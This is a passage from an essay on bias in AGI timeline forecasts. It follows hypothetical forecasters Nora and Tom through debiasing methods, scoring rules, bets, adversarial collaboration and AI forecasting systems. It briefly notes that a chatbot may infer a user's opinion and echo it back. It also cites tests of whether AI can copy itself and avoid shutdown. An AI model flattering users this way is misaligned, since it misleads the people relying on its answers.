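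We can't use the belief-movement test to choose between these readings. Augenblick and Rabin show that if someone reports only an expected value, such as an expected date, any series of changes could be rational. To apply the test, we would need the probabilities Kokotajlo gave for a fixed event at each point. Suppose his probability of AGI by the end of 2027 had gone from 50% to 40%, then to 15% and back to 50%. These figures are invented, but they roughly follow the pattern of his medians. His movement would be 0.195 so far and 0.445 once the outcome is known. A rational forecaster's beliefs could easily move that much.

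Events in the next two years could tell us more:

| What happens | If he follows the evidence | If AGI always seems imminent |
|---|---|---|
| A Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027 | His forecast was right | His forecast was right |
| None by mid-2028, but progress is still very fast | New date a year or two away | New date a year or two away |
| Anthropic's progress returns to its old rate during 2027 | Dates move later by about as much as they moved earlier in November | Dates hardly move, or he turns to a more favourable measure |
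| None by mid-2028, and progress has slowed sharply | AGI median can move beyond five years | AGI median stays within five years |

The two readings lead to different predictions only if progress slows. By mid-2028, the central estimates from all the simple methods the group published in November will have passed. If AI still hasn't replaced human researchers by then, the group will have to explain which of its assumptions failed.

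Valentine's check in January 2028 has also become more informative for the AI Futures Project than it was in 2025. Tom gave a 99% chance that AGI won't have arrived by then. If it hasn't, the result will favour his view by about 1.5 to 1 over that of an author who gave AGI a 35% chance of arriving by that date, and by about 2.8 to 1 over that of an author who gave it 65%. Those ratios would justify a noticeable revision, but not giving up the idea that AGI is near.

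But the November forecasts may never be properly checked, because they assume no substantial deliberate slowdown and the same authors are calling for one. If governments or companies agree to slow down, AGI's absence in 2028 won't count against the forecast. Valentine had anticipated that if *AI 2027*'s predictions failed, people could similarly argue that publishing them had changed what happened.

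## Methods for reducing the bias, and how well they work

Before 2028, Nora can already try to reduce any bias in her forecast date. Psychologists and forecasting researchers have tested several ways to improve people's judgement, though rarely on forecasts about AI. Which of these would help Nora depends on whether the bias comes from motive, selection or deference.

### Arguing against one's own date

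In 1984 the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston compared two instructions for people judging new evidence on a disputed issue. They told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to consider the opposite by asking themselves whether they would have rated a study as highly if its results had come out the other way. A second experiment applied the same idea to how people test their impressions of someone's personality. In both, considering the opposite reduced bias more than being told to be fair. Kunda's "illusion of objectivity" may explain why, since people who already think they are being fair see nothing to change.

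This method addresses one-sided thinking, whether it comes from motive or another cause. When Nora rejects a study that points to 2060, she can ask whether she would still object if the same data and method had pointed to 2030. Researchers sometimes ask participants to do more. In *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, one group had to write at least three arguments for the opposite hypothesis.

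*How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* suggests that considering the opposite may work because people split the difference between two answers, or because they feel less certain and retreat to the middle. Either would move a correct forecast as readily as a biased one. A forecast date also has two opposites, an earlier one and a later one. If Nora's median is around 2030 and she thinks only of reasons for 2050, splitting the difference moves her to about 2040. If she also thinks of reasons for 2027, her median may hardly move, but she will probably spread her probabilities more widely.

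A 2013 study suggested that people's political views become more moderate when they have to explain how a policy would work. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* reports three failed attempts to replicate this finding, with 306, 405 and 343 participants. So Nora shouldn't expect to become more cautious just by writing out how AGI would come about by 2029.

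Nora could also pretend that the forecast is someone else's. People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, but *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?* cites evidence that they do this less when estimating how long other people will need. She might ask what she would think of her spreadsheet if a stranger had sent it to her as a forecast of fusion power.

### Making a different date easier to accept

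Another exercise is meant to weaken the forecaster's wish for her belief to be true. She plans in detail how she would live if it were false, which Yudkowsky and others call leaving a line of retreat. Nora could imagine that it is 2035 and AGI is still decades away, then decide whether she would go back to engineering, which parts of her work would still be useful, and which friendships would last. If she can accept that life, she has less reason to resist evidence that AGI is far off. Tom could do the same for a future in which AI designs better bridges than he does by the time he is 40. The exercise should help if motivated reasoning works as it is supposed to, but there don't seem to be any trials of it on forecasters.

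In *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, Seth Herd warns that confirmation bias acts at several stages of thinking, so its effects compound on complicated questions. A reader proposed keeping several conflicting pictures of a subject in mind and developing each one, including those one doesn't currently believe. Herd agreed that this could help with bias in how people frame a question, but expected people to still react badly to the pictures they dislike.

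For a timeline, the pictures can be separate models. Nora might give 50% weight to a model in which AI soon automates AI research, 30% to one in which computing power runs short, and 20% to one in which current methods stall. If these imply a 70%, 30% and 5% chance of AGI by the end of 2029, her overall chance is:

0.5 × 70% + 0.3 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 45%

Her need for purpose could still influence the weights, but Tom can now see them and argue about them.

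Nora can also write down in advance what evidence would change her date. Valentine's proposed review in January 2028 is a simple version. A fuller one states the new forecast for each possible result, and those forecasts have to satisfy a rule:

current probability = (chance of result × probability if it happens) + (chance of no result × probability if it doesn't)

Suppose Nora plans to raise her probability that transformative AI will arrive by a certain date from 50% to 60% if AI passes some test, but to keep it at 50% if AI fails. Unless she is certain that AI will fail, her plan breaks the rule that her current probability should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold after the test, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is. She is planning to count a pass as evidence and ignore a failure, and she can see this before the test.

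### An hour of training

The best evidence for any of these methods comes from the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament sponsored by US intelligence. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes four years of experiments in which the project randomly assigned volunteers to training or no training. The training took an hour at most and taught people to start from a comparison class by asking how often similar things have happened before, to average several estimates, and to watch for common biases.

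| Year | Brier score without training | With training | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

The project used an older version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2. On yes-or-no questions, halving the project's scores makes them comparable with Nora's and Tom's.

In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick a box to record which principle they had used. Forecasts that relied on comparison classes were the most accurate, although forecasters may have used comparison classes mostly when good ones were easy to find. Chang and colleagues also reviewed earlier research and concluded that merely telling people about biases is the least effective approach. So reading about motivated reasoning probably won't rid Nora of it.

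These gains may not carry over to AGI forecasts. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that questions in the first two years stayed open for 102 days on average, and none for much more than a year. One asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by the end of 2011. Few of the volunteers can have had a strong personal motive to believe either answer, so the training mostly corrected ordinary mistakes, and its effect on such a motive is unknown.

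Motives can also influence which comparison class a forecaster chooses. Nora can compare AGI with technologies that improved exponentially, while the professor can compare it with earlier promises by AI researchers.

### Combining forecasts

Averaging many people's forecasts removes errors that differ from person to person, but not errors they share. If everyone's date is off by the same b years, and their individual errors are independent with a standard deviation of s years, the expected squared error of the average of n dates is:

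b² + s²/n

Suppose a shared need for purpose makes the forecasts of Nora's colleagues five years too early, and their individual errors are independent with a standard deviation of ten years. One colleague's expected squared error is 25 + 100 = 125, a typical error of about 11 years. For the average of 25 colleagues, it is 25 + 4 = 29, or about 5.4 years. Asking a thousand more colleagues would not bring the typical error below five years, because averaging does not reduce the bias they share.

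*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the Good Judgment Project beat the simple average of the crowd partly by fine-tuning how it combined forecasts. One common adjustment moves the combined probability further from 50%, on the assumption that each forecaster holds a different piece of the evidence. If ten people took their date from the same author, this adjustment would worsen the effect of their deference.

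The project also tested whether forecasters do better when they talk to each other. In the first year it randomly assigned people to work alone, to work alone but see the spread of other people's forecasts, or to join a team. Among people without training, average scores in a question's last week were 0.31, 0.30 and 0.22 respectively, where lower is better. Teams did best because members shared information and discussed their reasons. Nora may gain less from talking to her colleagues, because they all chose the same field, while the project's teams were formed at random.

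Reviewers from outside the field can help reduce bias from both motive and deference, but they can be inaccurate even without a stake in the answer, as the superforecasters were about AI in the 2022 tournament. They may be more useful with a narrower task. For example, Nora could list her candidate trends without the AGI dates they imply and ask a reviewer to rank them by data quality. Physicists do something similar when they hide a result from themselves until they have settled how to analyse it.

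Delphi surveys need different corrections at different stages. In *Biases in future-oriented Delphi studies*, Winkler and Moser (2016) link desirability bias and the effects of wording and recently seen numbers to the experts' first estimates. In later rounds, experts may follow the majority or cling to their original view. Winkler and Moser recommend adapting the survey's design to each bias. For AI timelines, organisers could recruit people with opposing stakes and report each group's dates separately. Between rounds, they could circulate the arguments without the numbers, so that nobody could simply move to the average.

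### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes one that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The institute recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned participants were all experts, recommended by the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters.

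The project mainly concerned the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100, but it also included a question about the year when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future.

| Median answer | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
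| Chance of AI better than humans in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force | 2045 | 2450 |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Neither group moved far towards the other, and some of the movement wasn't caused by argument. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention AI risk had started to get from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

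Participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions that will be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer should reduce the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average. So even good evidence about the next few years would leave about 95% of the disagreement.

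Although this evidence is about risk rather than timelines, it is still relevant to comparing invested and uninvested forecasters. The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main cause of their disagreement. Both thought very capable AI would probably exist by 2100, but their estimates of when it would displace humans differed by 405 years. The institute traced much of the disagreement to general views of the world. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group reasoned from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived.

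The institute didn't rule out motivated reasoning. But the sceptics, who had presumably invested less of their lives in AI, were no easier to persuade, so a forecaster's refusal to change her forecast is poor evidence that she has a stake in it. For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds. That could mean they deferred to their peers, though the institute thought it more likely that they would see such a change as a sign of new evidence.

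### Rewards for honest probabilities

Scoring rules and bets mainly address strategic exaggeration, by giving people a reason to say what they believe. Suppose Nora believes that an event has probability p but reports q. If it happens, her Brier score is (1 − q)², and if it doesn't, her score is q². Her expected score is therefore:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Her report doesn't affect the first term, and the second is smallest when q equals p, so her expected score is best when she reports the probability she believes. If she believes 50% but says 70% to alarm a minister, her expected score worsens from 0.25 to 0.29.

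Some scoring rules lack this property. If the score were the gap between forecast and outcome, without squaring, someone who thought an event 60% likely would expect a score of 0.48 for saying 60% and 0.40 for saying 100%. Lower scores are better, so she would gain by exaggerating.

The Brier score only rewards Nora for reporting what she believes. If wishful thinking has already raised her estimate from 40% to 50%, she will honestly report 50%. Scores can reduce this kind of bias if they make her care more about accuracy, or if she gets enough of them to notice that her forecasts lean in one direction.

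A financial incentive for accuracy is weaker when the question closes further in the future. If a sponsor charges Nora $1,000 times her Brier score, exaggerating her forecast by 20 percentage points costs her $40 on average. With a discount rate of 5% a year, that is equivalent to losing nearly $40 today if the question closes in 102 days, but about $9 if it closes in 30 years.

AGI might also change what money is worth. If a dollar after AGI is worth only a fraction w of a dollar without it, her best report is no longer p but:

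pw / (pw + 1 − p)

If p is 50% and w is 0.2, she does best by reporting 17%. The reward would then make her stated forecast later than her real one, whatever she believed. If she expected AGI to kill everyone, w would be zero and she would do best by reporting 0%.

If someone bets that a catastrophe will happen and it does, nobody will be there to collect. One remedy is to arrange the bet like a loan. Say Tom pays Nora $1,000 in December 2026, and she owes him $1,500 three years later if AGI hasn't arrived. She can use the money while she still expects to need it. If $1,000 would otherwise grow by 5% a year to $1,158, Nora expects to gain on average if she puts the chance of AGI by then above about 23%, and Tom does if he puts it below that.

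In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan bet Yudkowsky that AI wouldn't end the world by 2030. Caplan paid $100 at once, and Yudkowsky is to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if Caplan is right. The implied interest is about 5.5% a year above inflation, which many people pay on ordinary loans, so accepting the terms doesn't prove a strong belief in doom. The sum is also very small compared with a life's work, and the lender has to trust that the borrower will still have the money in 2030.

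### AI systems as judges

An AI forecasting system has no career change to justify, so it might seem to offer the disinterested forecasts that this subject lacks. It is also cheap. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander describes paying $8 for a forecast about the common cold that took five minutes and cited 212 sources.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported no statistically clear difference between several AI systems and superforecasters. ForecastBench, the institute's continuing test, takes half its questions from data series such as share prices and half from prediction platforms. The best system, from Cassi AI, scored slightly higher than the superforecasters on the platform questions. The lack of a clear difference doesn't establish that the systems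 and superforecasters are equally accurate, and the institute warned that its comparison relied on human forecasts from 2024.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that those superforecasters had worked mostly alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas they normally work in teams. It also pointed out that an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices the model had seen, which suggests that the model copied them. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a stake of its own.

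*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compares each forecaster with the price ForecastBench supplied with the question. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than that price. With so many entries, a few would beat the price by luck, and after correcting for this, none demonstrably did better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who had also seen the price, came closest. The institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price, on an index where answering 50% to everything scores 50. With the price they scored 68.1, but they would have scored 70.9 by copying it exactly.

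Newer results don't rely on the outdated human forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to rule out chance. In the second quarter of 2025, they had won by 20 points. The best AI systems therefore seem to be about as good as top human forecasters on short questions.

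In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, attributes much of AI forecasting systems' strength to their ability to base nearly every part of a forecast on historical frequencies and detailed analysis. AGI, however, has no close precedent from which to calculate such frequencies. The nearest thing to a market price for AGI timelines comes from forecasting sites, whose users chose to think about AI, so a system that copied their forecasts would also copy any selection effect.

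An AI system has no career, but it can still be biased. AI companies train their models on text, and many of the people who write at length about AGI's arrival care a great deal about it. A model could learn their dates without sharing their motives, much as Nora might borrow a date from a colleague. The companies then train the models further, and some of them profit when investors expect rapid progress. These influences may have little effect on the dates that models give, but we can't determine that from their scores on forecasts of share prices and elections. Alexander adds that, at worst, a chatbot may work out a user's opinion from earlier conversations and repeat it back to them.

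Researchers could look for such a bias by asking models from several companies for AGI dates, then repeating the question while blocking searches for articles by people who work in AI. A large change would show how much the forecasts depend on those authors, though not whether the authors are wrong.

Forecasters would also have to accept answers they disliked. Alexander asked two systems about the chance of a treaty between the US and China to slow down AI, a cause his movement was putting money and energy into. Their estimates were 1% and 2.2%. He decided that the question was unlike those on which such systems have performed well, and admitted that it was "a bad look" to reject their answers the first time they conflicted with his worldview. His reason may be sound, but it would have been more convincing if he had decided how much weight to give the estimates before seeing them.

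### A checklist applied to Nora's forecast

Suppose Nora now reviews her 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2029. The figures are invented.

| Step | Cause it addresses | What happens | Her forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the question | Confusion, not bias | She writes down what counts as AGI and allows for a government slowdown, as she had before | 50% |
| Plan for being wrong | Motive | She describes her life in 2035 without AGI and starts paying into a pension again | 50% |
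| Trace borrowed opinions | Deference | Four of six colleagues who agreed with her had relied on a report she had already counted | 41% |
| Hide the dates | Motive | Tom ranks her five trends without seeing the dates they imply, and she switches to his first choice | 35% |
| Consider both opposites | Motive | She finds a reason for a later date that she had already included, and one for an earlier date that she had missed | 38% |
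| Consult an outside forecast | Motive and selection | An AI system with no access to her earlier conversations gives 30% | 36% |

For the third step, Nora had raised her odds by a tenth for each colleague who agreed with her. Removing four of them divides her odds of 1 to 1 by 1.1⁴, or about 1.46, leaving a probability of 41%. For the last step, she had decided beforehand to give the AI system a quarter of the weight, so her new figure is 0.75 × 38% + 0.25 × 30% = 36%. If the rest of her timeline keeps its proportions, her median moves from 2029 to 2031.

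She then chooses evidence that could change her mind again. She gives a 60% chance that by December 2027 AI will complete a particular month-long engineering project without help, and decides that success would raise her 36% to 48%. The rule for planned revisions then fixes what she must do if AI fails:

(36% − 0.6 × 48%) / 0.4 = 18%

She gives both figures to Tom, who will hold her to them. Every three months she also forecasts 20 short-term questions about AI and 20 about other technologies, so she can correct any bias that appears only in her AI forecasts.
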